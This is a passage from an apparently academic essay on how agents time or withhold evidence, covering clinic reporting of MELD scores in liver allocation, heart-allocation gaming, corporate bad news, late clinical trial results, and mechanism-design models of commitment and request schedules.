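Under the US rule, a clinic whose patient has improved to 10 gets him a higher score by missing the deadline than by meeting it, at least until the score of 15 expires too. Under the Eurotransplant rule, missing the deadline can never give a higher score than reporting, because it reduces the score to 6, the minimum. Neither rule gives the clinic a reason to report an improvement before the deadline.

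In *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Liver Allocation*, Nemati, Icten and colleagues (2020) point out that the freedom to choose when to report creates opportunities to game the system. They used clinical data to calculate how much a single patient could gain. The calculation shows that a clinic has a reason to time its reports, but not that it does so.

### What the reporting dates show

The most direct evidence is in *Strategic Timing of Reports in the US Market for Livers* (Gordon, Katariya and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2021), a chapter of Muñoz-Rodríguez's doctoral thesis. It uses the US transplant authority's records to examine when in the renewal period clinics report changes in MELD scores. According to Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, clinics promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority, while reports of changes that lower it cluster near the deadline. Their account is second-hand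 and gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how long the delays are or how many patients they affect. It also isn't independent, because Muñoz-Rodríguez worked on both studies.

A strategic clinic would produce this pattern, but an honest one could too. Suppose that scores last 90 days and that, on any day, patients are as likely to improve as to get worse. Patients who get worse feel ill and come in for a test within a week. Patients who improve have no reason to come in, so the clinic doesn't learn of the improvement until it tests them for the deadline. The clinic reports every result the day it gets it. OPTN then hears about a deterioration within a week of its happening, but about an improvement 45 days after it happens, on average, although the clinic has hidden nothing.

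Registry studies confirm that sicker patients are scored more often. *MELD-Na Alterations on the Liver Transplant Waiting List* (Silberhumer, Györi and colleagues, 2023) covers 36,806 US patients who joined the list between 2011 and 2015. The median gap between scores was 43 days, but it varied widely with the patient's eventual outcome.

| What happened to the patient | Median days between scores | Median days between the last two scores |
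|---|---|---|
| Received a transplant | 24 | 8 |
| Died on the list | 28 | 14 |
| Left the list because he was too healthy | 107 | 127 |

Some of this difference comes from the rules, which require more frequent updates for higher scores, and patients who left because they were too healthy had joined the list with lower scores. The short gaps for patients who died suggest that clinics were following their illness closely, but a clinic trying to get them a liver would also have sent each new high score quickly.

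Two other figures fit the strategic account less well. If clinics were good at catching patients at their worst, a patient's last score before a transplant should often be their highest. The last score was the highest for 37 percent of transplant patients, compared with 51 percent of those who died on the list, but the comparison is weak because dying patients usually get worse until the end. Clinics also took 1,050 patients off the list because they had become too healthy. An agent who wants a liver for every patient, regardless of health, would not do that. But these patients had little chance of being offered a liver, so the clinics gave up little by removing them.

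Brock, Washburn and Marvin (2019), in *Use of rapid Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) increases*, studied 70,500 US patients who joined the list between 2003 and 2013 and found a median gap of 23 days between measurements. They excluded patients with only one score on record. Large rises within 30 days were associated with more measurements and shorter gaps, as both explanations predict.

Part of this relationship comes from how Brock and colleagues defined a rise. They used the highest score in a 30-day window, and a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. When two scores were more than 30 days apart, they divided the change by the number of 30-day periods between them. A 10-point rise therefore counts as 10 if the scores are 20 days apart and about 3 if they are 90 days apart.

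In Germany, the rules themselves produce some of the asymmetry. In *Peak-MELD scores, a disease trajectory associated with reduced access to liver transplantation*, Jamme, Allgeier and colleagues (2026) report that their Munich hospital followed the national guideline by recalculating scores at fixed intervals or when a higher score became apparent. A clinic that follows this guideline will report deteriorations early and improvements on schedule, even if it has no strategic motive.

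The Munich study also suggests that a brief high score may not be worth much. Of 109 patients, 12 had a rise of at least five points within a month, followed by a fall. They waited a median of 377 days for a transplant, compared with 85 for the others. Infections often cause such rises, and a patient with an uncontrolled infection can't have a transplant until he recovers. With only 12 patients, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Jamme and colleagues suggest holding a patient's score steady for a while after a peak, so that he doesn't lose his chance of a liver, but they warn of unintended consequences. Holding the score would also make a single high result more valuable to a clinic that times its tests.

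### How to tell a strategic clinic from an honest one

Hospital records could separate the two explanations better than the registry can, because they include tests the clinic never reported. Patients in the hospital are especially informative because doctors draw their blood often for medical reasons, so the clinic learns of an improvement within days. If improvements in these patients still reached OPTN only at the deadline, lack of knowledge would not explain the delay. But busy staff might have put off reports that weren't urgent. One could test this by checking whether they also put off reports that would raise a patient's priority.

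Hospital records are less useful when patients are at home. A clinic that doesn't invite an improving patient in for a test may want to protect his score or spare him the trip, and the records look the same either way.

Another test is whether the delays are longer where several transplant centers compete for the same livers, since competition affects a center's incentives but not its patients' symptoms. Competition mattered under the older US system, in which intensive care raised a liver patient's priority. When that rule ended in 2002, the use of intensive care fell most in areas with several centers. McMichael (2024), who analyzed data on US organ donations, transplants and waiting lists, also finds that the measures of urgency have been open to manipulation in practice, particularly for heart and liver patients. This is evidence that centers have a motive to obtain priority, but it doesn't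 show that they delay reports to get it.

Heart allocation provides a similar before-and-after comparison. In 2018, the United States began sorting adult heart patients into six levels of urgency, based partly on the devices that support them. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device placed in the aorta, went into the second most urgent level, while those with a long-term implanted pump went into the fourth. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of patients with a balloon pump before their transplant rose from 7.0 percent before the change to 24.9 percent after it.

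A new allocation rule is unlikely to have more than tripled the medical need for balloon pumps. Some patients did benefit from the device, though, and the overall figures don't show which patients received it only to gain priority. Its risks include bleeding and poor blood flow to the abdominal organs.

This manipulation differs from a late report because the doctor changes the patient's treatment and then reports it truthfully and on time. The liver score also leaves some room for it. Dialysis lowers creatinine, so the formula sets creatinine to 3 for anyone who had at least two dialysis sessions in the week before the test. This would raise the score of the man in the first example from 16 to 28. The rule has a good medical reason, but it makes the score depend on a treatment decision.

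Regulators evaluate heart transplant centers on their results, and the periods for reporting data end in April and October. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that some centers turn down riskier hearts as these dates approach. They warn that monthly figures are hard to interpret because the supply of hearts also changes with the seasons. For example, it rises in December and January, when deaths from strokes increase.

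### Do companies delay bad news?

Outsiders can't see when a manager learned something, so researchers have to infer delay from other evidence. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) used share prices in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* They reasoned that if managers let good news out as it arrives but store up bad news, investors will already know much of the good news when the company announces it.

Kothari and colleagues concluded that managers on average delay bad news. They looked at announcements of dividend changes and at managers' earnings forecasts, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to bad news than to good. Prices would react this way if good news tended to leak before the announcement and bad news did not. Suppose a piece of news changes a company's value by 10, up or down. If the news is good and leaks have already raised the share price by 6, the price rises by only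 4 on the announcement. If the news is bad and the manager has kept it to himself, the price falls by the full 10.

This difference has other possible explanations. Companies are reluctant to cut dividends, so a cut may be bigger news than an increase. Managers may also issue a warning only when the bad news is serious. The price would then fall further after bad news even if managers announced everything on the day they learned it.

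Some managers do release bad news early. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, found that companies gave advance warning of about 25 percent of large negative earnings surprises, but of fewer than 10 percent of other earnings announcements. He attributed this to the risk of lawsuits and of damage to managers' reputations if investors think they hid something. The two studies can both be right, because investors got no warning of about three quarters of the large negative surprises in Skinner's sample.

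Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, used short selling (bets that a share price will fall) that public information could not explain as a sign of bad news that managers had not yet disclosed. Companies with more of this unexplained short selling disclosed less bad news. This tendency was weaker where the risk of lawsuits was higher, and stronger where managers had more to gain from a high share price. Both differences fit a strategic explanation. However, the measure depends on short sellers being right about what managers know, and they may sometimes just be pessimistic.

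Evidence about motive is stronger when the date on which the manager benefits doesn't depend on the news. Aboody and Kasznik (2000), in *CEO Stock Option Awards and the Timing of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, studied chief executives who received stock options on a fixed schedule. An option lets its holder buy shares later, usually at the price on the day of the award, so the executive gains if the price is low that day. Aboody and Kasznik found that companies delayed good news and brought forward bad news before these awards. A general reluctance to announce bad news can't explain this, because it would lead companies to delay bad news.

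Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, studied the months in which chief executives became free to sell shares they had been granted, and so stood to gain from a high share price. The companies had set these months years earlier, so current news could not have influenced the choice. In those months, companies released 20 percent more news whose timing they could choose. Other news did not increase.

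These two studies show that managers time news for their own benefit, which is harder to conclude from price reactions alone. But they cover short periods around known dates, so they don't show how long managers hold back bad news in an ordinary month.

### Are late clinical trial results strategic?

US law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examines 4,209 trials that were due to report.

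| When the sponsor reported | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not by the time of the study | 1,523 | 36.2% |

These figures show that most sponsors broke the rule, but not that they did so to hide anything. A university with nobody to fill in the forms will be late with good and bad results alike. Lateness is strategic only if the sponsor chooses it to influence other people's decisions, which usually means it depends on what the results show.

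The difference affects how to interpret a missing result. Suppose half of all trials have favorable results. The table shows two ways that 41 percent of sponsors could meet the deadline.

| | Favorable results on time | Unfavorable results on time | Probability that a missing result is favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness doesn't depend on the result | 41% | 41% | 0.50 |
| Sponsors delay unfavorable results | 60% | 22% | 0.34 |

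The compliance rate is the same in both cases, so a doctor can't use it to determine whether a missed deadline is bad news about the treatment.

Differences among sponsors suggest that late reporting is partly due to poor administration. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for sponsors that were neither companies nor part of the US government, and about twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. If fear of losing sales were the main cause of late reports, companies should have done worse than universities. Large sponsors are more likely to have staff who handle the reports and know the deadlines. However, a company that is usually punctual could still report its worst results late, and an average would not reveal this.

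To detect strategic timing, researchers need to know the results of unpublished trials. *Effect of the Statistical Significance of Results on the Time to Completion and Publication of Randomized Efficacy Trials* (Ioannidis, 1998) followed 109 trials run by two HIV research groups, including unpublished ones. The table gives the median times for each stage.

| Stage | Positive results | Negative results |
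|---|---|---|
| From the end of the trial to submission to a journal | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
| From submission to publication | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |

Here the delay did depend on the results. Some of it arose after the researchers had submitted their papers, so it wasn't entirely their choice. Even the slower submissions may not show that researchers intended to mislead. A researcher who expects journals to reject a negative result may write up a positive one first, and readers then get the same skewed evidence as if he had meant to hide the negative result.

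## Must the principal bind herself in advance?

The Friday deadline example showed that an agent may ignore a threat the principal would rather not carry out. How much she loses by being unable to commit depends largely on whether he already has his evidence or still has to pay for it.

### When the agent already has the evidence

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) uses the example of a dean who sets a professor's salary. She wants to pay him what he is worth, and he wants as much as he can get. Half the professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90. The remaining quarter have evidence that they are worth only 30, but they can hide it.

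If the dean can't commit, the professors worth 90 show their evidence and the others say nothing. She pays a silent professor 50, the average value of the silent group.

Now suppose she can commit. A professor with bad news will reveal it only if she pays him at least as much as she would if he stayed silent. But she wants the information so that she can pay him less. She therefore can't gain by paying the two groups differently, and only has to choose one salary for both.

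| Salary after silence or bad news | Average squared error over all professors |
|---|---|
| 30 | 450 |
| 40 | 225 |
| 50 | 150 |
| 60 | 225 |

The best salary for a professor who shows no evidence is 50, which the principal would pay even without commitment. Paying only 30 for silence would remove the reason to hide bad news, but it would underpay the professors who have nothing to show, and there are twice as many of them as professors with bad news.

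Hart and colleagues prove that commitment adds nothing in a broad class of such problems, under these conditions:

- The agent wants a higher reward whatever his evidence shows.
- He can show everything he has, and he can pass for anyone who has less.
- Whatever the principal believes, she has one ideal reward and is worse off the further she moves from it in either direction.
- The agent reveals everything when he has nothing to gain by hiding it, and the principal takes unexpected proof at face value.

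The last condition excludes equilibria in which the dean ignores all evidence and so nobody shows any.

The result can fail if any of these conditions fails. Suppose that half of professors are worth 60 and have no evidence, and half are worth 30 and can prove it. The second group would now like a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one brings unwanted duties. Without commitment, nobody shows evidence and everyone gets 45. With commitment, the dean can promise 30 to professors who prove they are worth 30 and 75 to those who show nothing. Professors who are worth 30 then show their evidence, because 30 is 20 away from their ideal salary and 75 is 25 away. The dean now pays them what they are worth, but she has to keep her promise of 75 to professors she knows are worth 60.

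Hart and colleagues apply their result to the right to silence. US courts are not allowed to hold a defendant's silence against him, and in the model, committing to ignore silence can't make judgments more accurate. But accuracy is the only goal in the model, and a legal system may have other reasons for the rule.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the result to several agents, such as departments competing for one job slot. A department will admit that its case is weak only if doing so improves its chances, but the dean wants to know which cases are weak so that she can reduce those departments' chances.

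In Dye's model, suppose that each department's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and that department A has evidence with probability 0.5 and department B with probability 0.75. Based on the thresholds calculated earlier, the dean estimates A's value at 0.41 if A is silent and B's at 0.33 if B is silent. The best rule gives the slot to A unless B proves a value above both 0.41 and anything A has proved. She doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance, because it always favors the department she expects to be more valuable.

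*Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), gives a more general condition. Under the best rule the principal could commit to, the agent may have several plans that are equally good for him. If they are also equally good for her, commitment has no value. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows that when the agent has finitely many plans, commitment has no value as long as small changes to the best rule don't cause a sudden change in what she can achieve.

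Both conditions can easily fail when the agent has to pay for evidence. If the principal offers him just enough to make a test worthwhile, he doesn't care whether he runs it, but she does. If she then offers slightly less, he stops testing altogether.

### When the agent has to produce the evidence

In *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, Preusser (2022) considers an agent who designs a study to support a proposal he wants accepted. More informative studies cost him more. The principal can't observe which design he chooses, but the agent can prove how strong the resulting evidence is.

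Suppose that 40 of 100 projects are good. A funding agency gains 1 from funding a good project and loses 1 from funding a bad one, so without evidence it funds none. If it can't commit to a standard in advance, it will fund any project that the evidence shows is at least 50 percent likely to be good. Applicants therefore choose a lenient study that passes all 40 good projects and 40 of the 60 bad ones. The agency funds 80 projects and gains nothing overall. The next table shows what happens if it commits to a higher standard and studies are cheap.

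| Probability of a good project that the agency requires | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Agency's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no commitment) | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An agency that requires projects to have an 80 percent chance of being good must be prepared to reject one with a 70 percent chance, even though it would rather fund it. In equilibrium, the agency never has to reject such a project, because applicants design their studies to meet the standard.

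Preusser's argument that the principal typically gains nothing without commitment applies however cheap the study is. If she did gain, some of the evidence she accepted would be stronger than needed to persuade her. The agent could then run a slightly less informative study, which would cost him less and succeed more often. He would keep weakening it until the evidence only just persuaded her. With commitment, her result approaches the best she could hope for as the cost of studies falls toward zero.

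This argument requires that the agent can fine-tune his study. In many of the earlier examples, he could only choose whether to run a given test, and the principal often learned something without commitment. Suppose only one study exists, and it reveals for certain whether a project is good. If it costs an applicant 0.3 times the value of the funding, he will run it, because he has a 40 percent chance of success and gets nothing without it. If it costs 0.5 times that value, he won't.

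The agency can still get him to run the more expensive study by promising to fund one in six of the projects the study shows to be bad. His chance of funding is then 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5, just enough to cover the cost.

| Cost of the study, as a share of the value of funding | Bad projects the agency must fund | Net gain with commitment | Net gain without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
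| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50, so it doesn't offer this | 0 | 0 |

Preusser shows that the best rule may need this kind of compensation even when the agent can design his own study. In general, the principal accepts very strong evidence and rejects middling evidence, including some that would persuade her. She may also accept very weak evidence some of the time, so that the agent still has a chance of acceptance if an informative study goes against him.

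The promise to accept weak evidence is harder to keep than the threat to reject middling evidence, because the principal actually has to carry out the promise. In Preusser's example, a judge might build a reputation for acquitting defendants when the evidence is only just strong enough to convict, but it is unrealistic to expect her to convict people who are probably innocent just to reward the prosecutor for investigating. In the agency example, the agency could avoid the problem by paying part of the cost of the study.

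Commitment also matters when the principal does the checking herself, as Ben-Porath and colleagues explain in their survey. If agents tell the truth because they fear an audit, every audit confirms what they said, so the principal would rather save the expense. But if they expect her to skip the audits, they have no reason to tell the truth.

### Why it is enough to consider honest rules

A principal who can commit has very many rules to choose from, and an agent may respond to some of them with elaborate plans for testing and hiding results. The revelation principle lets the principal ignore most of these rules.

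Suppose a clinic's best plan under some rule is to run an extra test in the second week and hide the result if the patient has recovered. OPTN could instead adopt a rule under which it requests the test and its result, but treats a reported recovery exactly as it treated silence under the old rule. If the clinic obeys, it gets the same decisions as before. If it could gain by disobeying, it could also have gained by changing its plan under the old rule, which means the original plan was not its best. OPTN therefore loses nothing by considering only rules under which the clinic does best by testing only when asked and reporting everything it learns.

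Honest reporting doesn't by itself improve decisions. In this example, OPTN hears about the recovery but has promised not to act on it. The argument works only if OPTN can commit to this promise, because a clinic that expected OPTN to break it would go back to hiding the result.

When evidence is verifiable, the principal may also have to choose what to ask for after hearing the agent's claim. Ben-Porath and colleagues credit versions of this result to several papers, including Deneckere and Severinov's *Mechanism Design with Partial State Verifiability* (2008). In the general version, the agent says what he knows, the principal requests a particular piece of evidence, the agent sends it, and the principal decides.

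The request may have to be random. Suppose a judge pays a pianist $1 if he can play both classical music and blues, but there is time for only one piece. If the pianist chooses the piece, someone who knows only blues can pass. Instead, the judge can toss a coin to choose the style after the pianist claims both skills, and fine him $10 if he can't play it. A pianist with one skill would lose $4.50 on average by claiming both, so only those with both skills make the claim. If pianists had time to play everything they knew, the judge wouldn't need the coin.

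### What to request, and whom to ask first

In *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026) consider an agent who already knows the relevant fact but has to look for evidence of it. Their general procedure has seven stages, because the principal first recommends a way of gathering evidence and later asks for a particular piece of the evidence the agent found.

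The procedure becomes simpler if every set of evidence the agent might obtain includes one item that proves as much as the whole set. The principal can then always request that item, regardless of their preferences or her initial beliefs. For example, an employee who has produced 10 units of work might be able to show any smaller number. The employer should ask to see all 10, even if the employee would prefer to look less productive. For a clinic, the equivalent would be a complete, dated record of its tests. This result determines what the principal should request after a test, but not when a test is worth its cost, which still depends on her preferences and beliefs.

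If several agents compete for one prize, the principal can also choose the order in which to ask them for evidence. In *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2024), agents must pay to learn and prove their own value to the principal. Suppose two identical departments want a job slot from a dean. Each department's value to the dean is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and finding the evidence costs a department 0.6 times what the slot is worth to it. If the dean asks both for evidence and picks the better one, each has a 50 percent chance of getting the slot, so neither will pay for the evidence.

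She does better by asking one department at random and giving it the slot if it proves a value above 0.6. Otherwise she asks the other and picks the better of the two.

| What the department knows when the dean asks | Its chance of getting the slot |
|---|---|
| It is first | 58% |
| It is second | 70% |
| Only the rule, not its position | 62.5% |

A department that knew it was first would refuse to provide evidence, since its chance would be below 60 percent. The dean should therefore keep the order secret, so that either department will agree.

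This rule also works only if the dean commits to it in advance. Once the first department has proved a value of 0.65, she would like to ask the second as well, because she loses nothing by asking. If the departments expected this, each would again have only a 50 percent chance of getting the slot, and neither would look for evidence. She must also deny the slot to any department that refuses a request. If the first refuses and the second proves a value of only 0.1, she will regret that rule, because the first has an expected value of 0.5.

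### When a request goes unanswered

A penalty for silence works by removing the agent's reward for hiding bad news or for never looking. Whether the principal will want to impose it depends on why agents are silent.

Suppose a liver patient's last result leaves an 80 percent chance that he is urgent, and OPTN requests a new result by Friday. Sometimes the clinic can't test in time, for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. Otherwise it can run a perfect test at a small cost. If OPTN denies priority when it receives no result, the clinic will test whenever it can, since the result will probably preserve the patient's priority. The clinic will then submit no result only for patients who have recovered and patients it couldn't test.

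| Chance that the clinic can't test | Share of silent cases that are urgent | Wrong decisions if OPTN penalizes silence | Wrong decisions if OPTN overlooks silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 4% | 20% |
| 10% | 29% | 8% | 20% |
| 25% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 62% | 32% | 20% |

When the clinic can nearly always test, most patients it stays silent about have recovered, so OPTN is willing to impose the penalty. But there is a second equilibrium, in which the clinic expects OPTN to overlook silence and so doesn't pay for tests. Silence is then uninformative, and because the patient is still 80 percent likely to be urgent, OPTN does overlook it. OPTN can rule out this equilibrium by committing to the penalty in advance. If the clinic can't test 10 percent of the time, commitment reduces wrong decisions from 20 percent to 8 percent.

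All the remaining mistakes harm urgent patients whose clinics couldn't test. When such cases are common, a silent patient is more likely than not to be urgent, and OPTN won't want to impose the penalty. In this example, OPTN shouldn't commit to the penalty either, because it would cause more mistakes than it prevented.

A principal can benefit from committing to a penalty she would not want to impose, as an example in the survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues shows. An agent's value is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the principal gains only if she guesses it exactly. Every agent can prove his value except those worth 1,000, who are twice as common as agents of any other value. Without commitment, she guesses 1,000 after silence, so everyone stays silent and she is right 0.2 percent of the time. If she commits to guessing 0 after silence, everyone who has proof shows it, and she is right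 99.8 percent of the time. She is wrong only about the most valuable agents, those worth 1,000, who are silent because they have no proof.

If the principal wanted to minimize her squared error, these agents would do badly even without a deliberate penalty. Agents worth 61 or less would then hide their evidence, and her best guess after silence would be about 62.

Courts face a similar problem when a plaintiff can prove a loss but not its size. In *The Information-Forcing Dilemma*, Chiang explains that awarding nothing is harsh, while awarding the court's best guess gives future plaintiffs less reason to bring rigorous evidence. Courts therefore swing between the two.

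An exception for agents who can prove they couldn't produce the evidence would spare some of the innocent. The exception works best when the agent can't create the excuse himself. A laboratory closure may qualify, but a missed appointment is less convincing if the clinic was responsible for scheduling it.

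## Which request schedule limits the manipulation best?

In the two-period liver model of Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, OPTN decides at the end of period 2, so the right decision depends on whether the patient is urgent then. If OPTN ignored the clinic's incentives and tests had a moderate cost, it would request a test in period 2 only if it had received no evidence in period 1. This schedule is result-independent, because the request depends on whether the clinic has reported evidence but not on what the evidence showed. A clinic can exploit it by testing early, unasked, and reporting only a good result (one that shows an urgent patient) to avoid the later request. OPTN therefore needs a schedule that removes the clinic's reason to test early without adding too many tests or wrong decisions.

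Take a patient who is urgent in period 1 with probability μ₀ = 0.8. Persistence ρ is also 0.8, so without any evidence he is urgent in period 2 with probability 0.68. In each period, free evidence reaches a clinic that does not test with probability π = 0.5. A test costs the clinic c = 0.12 and OPTN k = 0.15. Priority is worth 1 to the clinic, and a correct decision is worth 1 to OPTN. Half of all tests only reveal what free evidence would have shown anyway, so it helps to work with effective costs:

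- For the clinic, γ = c/(1 − π) = 0.24.
- For OPTN, κ = k/(1 − π) = 0.30.

### How far a decision can respond to unrequested evidence

Even this small model allows 16 request schedules and 512 decision rules, or 8,192 combinations. OPTN can restrict itself to the incentive-compatible combinations, which must satisfy obedience and disclosure constraints. Obedience means the clinic's best choice is to test when asked and only then, and disclosure means its best choice is to report whatever it learns.

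Both are easy to satisfy when OPTN requests a test. It refuses priority if no result arrives, so a clinic gains nothing by hiding a bad result. The clinic will run the test if its chance of a good result is at least γ.

The difficulty arises when OPTN does not request a test. Write x(1), x(0) and x(∅) for its decision in period 2 after good evidence, bad evidence and silence, where 1 means priority and 0 means refusal. The clinic will disclose everything only if silence is never better for it than evidence, so x(1) and x(0) must both be at least x(∅). Now let μ be the probability that the patient is urgent, given what the clinic reported in period 1. Having evidence instead of staying silent raises the clinic's expected decision by

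D = μx(1) + (1 − μ)x(0) − x(∅)

A test adds this only when free evidence would not have arrived, so it is worth (1 − π)D to the clinic. The clinic will leave the test alone if this is no more than c, which means that D is no more than γ. Together, the two constraints require

0 ≤ D ≤ γ

Where OPTN requests no test, the clinic's test cost limits how much OPTN's decision can depend on new evidence. If tests are free for the clinic, D must be zero, and the decision cannot depend on new evidence at all. The clinic would test if good evidence had any chance of winning priority, and would hide bad evidence that had any chance of losing it.

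Since the decision is yes or no, OPTN's only sensible response to unrequested evidence is to refuse priority by default and grant it if good evidence arrives. D then equals μ, the patient's chance of being urgent, so this works only if μ is no higher than γ.

| Report in period 1 | Chance that the patient is urgent in period 2 | Can OPTN respond to new evidence without requesting it? (γ = 0.24) |
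|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | No |
| None | 0.68 | No |
| Bad | 0.20 | Yes |

### Asking again after good news

Judging by the table, a result-dependent schedule limits the manipulation best. OPTN requests nothing in period 1. In period 2 it requests a test unless the clinic has already reported bad evidence. It grants priority only if good evidence arrives in period 2.

After a bad report, OPTN will refuse priority unless it sees favorable evidence, so the clinic has no reason to hide evidence. The clinic also won't test voluntarily, because its 20 percent chance of success is less than its effective cost of 0.24. OPTN doesn't want the test either, because without it OPTN would be wrong with probability 0.2 if no free evidence arrived, which is less than its effective cost of 0.30.

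If the clinic stayed silent, OPTN would lean toward granting priority, so a clinic that learned of a recovery would keep quiet. With a lower starting belief, OPTN would lean toward refusal, and the clinic would have no reason to hide a recovery. But the clinic would then test without a request, because its chance of success would still exceed γ. OPTN would also want this test from an honest clinic, because OPTN's risk of error without it is 0.32.

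OPTN makes the request after a good report only because it cannot trust the clinic. Without it, OPTN's risk of error would be only 0.2, and free evidence from a trustworthy clinic would correct half of those mistakes. But the clinic will withhold free evidence of a recovery if doing so preserves its patient's priority.

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez prove that this is the least testing that secures full disclosure if OPTN always makes the decision it thinks is more likely to be right. Their proof covers values of γ between 1 − ρ and the chance that a patient with no early report is urgent, which here is the range from 0.20 to 0.68. If OPTN dropped either request, the clinic would hide evidence or run tests without being asked.

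The schedule also removes the reason for an early test. OPTN treats a good early report the same as no report, so the clinic gains nothing by submitting one. An early test can still reveal a recovery and save the clinic a later test that would probably fail, but this is worth only 0.002 on average, and the early test costs 0.12.

The next table gives the results for 100 patients. OPTN's payoff is its share of correct decisions minus its average spending on tests. If OPTN asks only after silence, clinics test all 100 patients early and report only the 80 good results, which win priority even for the 16 patients who then recover.

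| Schedule in period 2 | Tests | Non-urgent patients given priority | Urgent patients refused | OPTN's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only after silence, if clinics were honest | 50 | 4 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Ask only after silence, given how clinics respond | 100 | 16 | 2 | 0.670 |
| Ask after silence or a good report | 90 | 0 | 1 | 0.855 |

By requesting a test for 90 percent of patients instead of 50 percent, OPTN recovers most of what it lost to manipulation. Giving everyone priority without any tests would earn 0.68, which is more than OPTN earns under the exploited schedule.

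Under the new schedule, the clinic is indifferent between disclosing and hiding what it learns in period 1. A clinic that hid a recovery would receive a request, ignore it and lose priority unless free evidence showed that the patient had become urgent again. A clinic that reported the recovery would end up in the same position. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez assume that an indifferent agent discloses, but the tests and decisions here are the same either way.

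For the same reason, OPTN could request a result from every patient in period 2 and get the same outcome. Clinics that knew of a recovery would let the deadline pass. Exempting their patients therefore doesn't affect the outcome, and the important change from the exploited schedule is the request after a good report.

### Approving after good news and not asking again

After a good report, OPTN can also grant the patient priority, request no further test and ignore any later evidence of recovery. The clinic then has no reason to hide that evidence or to run another test. After silence or a bad report, OPTN proceeds as before.

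This rule distorts the decision because OPTN promises a patient priority even if it later learns that the patient has recovered. Two patients with the same current results can get different decisions because of what their clinics reported earlier.

Whether the saving justifies the distortion depends on one comparison. Another test after a good report ensures a correct decision, which earns OPTN 1 − k. Approving without one is right with probability ρ. OPTN therefore prefers to ask again if k is below 1 − ρ. In terms of effective cost, the threshold is

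κ̄ = (1 − ρ)/(1 − π)

If the OPTN could trust the clinic, it would stop asking at a lower effective cost, 1 − ρ, because free evidence would reveal some recoveries. Between that cost and the one at which it actually stops, the OPTN asks only because the clinic would otherwise conceal those recoveries.

Approving after good news has a second requirement. A good early report now guarantees priority, so the clinic must find an early test too expensive to run in pursuit of one. This holds if γ is at least

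γ̄ = (1 − ρ)[μ₀ − (1 − μ₀)(1 − π)]/π

The same threshold determines whether the clinic would exploit the original schedule (the one OPTN would choose if it ignored the clinic's incentives), because a good early report has the same effect under that schedule. In the running example, γ̄ is 0.28 and γ is 0.24, so the clinic would test early. OPTN would prefer to ask again in any case, since k is 0.15 and 1 − ρ is 0.20.

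| | An early test is too expensive for the clinic (γ ≥ γ̄) | An early test pays (γ < γ̄) |
|---|---|---|
| OPTN's test cost k is below 1 − ρ | Ask again after a good report | Ask again after a good report |
| OPTN's test cost k is above 1 − ρ | Approve after a good report | Ask again after a good report |

These results apply to intermediate costs. Both κ and γ must exceed 1 − ρ, but κ must be low enough for OPTN to want a test after silence, and γ low enough for the clinic to run it.

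Approval is best if, for example, ρ is still 0.8 but μ₀ is 0.6, free evidence arrives with probability 0.2, and a test costs each party 0.32. Both effective costs are then 0.40, above the thresholds of κ̄ = 0.25 and γ̄ = 0.28.

| After a good report | Tests per 100 patients | Non-urgent patients given priority | Urgent patients refused | OPTN's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 92 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.693 |
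| Approve | 80 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.707 |

Asking again would prevent 2.4 mistakes, but the 12 extra tests would cost OPTN as much as 3.8 mistakes.

In this case OPTN can keep its original schedule. A clinic with a good early report would hide any later recovery, and its patient would get priority regardless. The decisions and tests are the same as under the approval rule. OPTN's payoff is only 0.005 below the 0.712 it would get from honest clinics. So if tests are expensive enough, manipulation can reduce the payoff from a result-independent schedule only slightly.

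### When tests are very cheap or very expensive

Suppose in the running example that a test costs each party only 0.05, so both effective costs are 0.10. OPTN wants a current result for everyone. Every clinic will comply, because even a patient with a bad early result has a 20 percent chance of being urgent. The original schedule already requires a current result for everyone. An early report changes neither the request nor the decision, so the clinic has no reason to test early. OPTN's payoff is 0.95.

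If tests are cheap for the clinic but not for OPTN, the exemption after bad news no longer works. With c at 0.05 and k back at 0.15, a clinic that had reported a recovery would test again on its own, hoping for a good result. OPTN could refuse to consider that result, but clinics would then hide recoveries in period 1. OPTN does best by requesting a test for everyone, which gives it 0.85.

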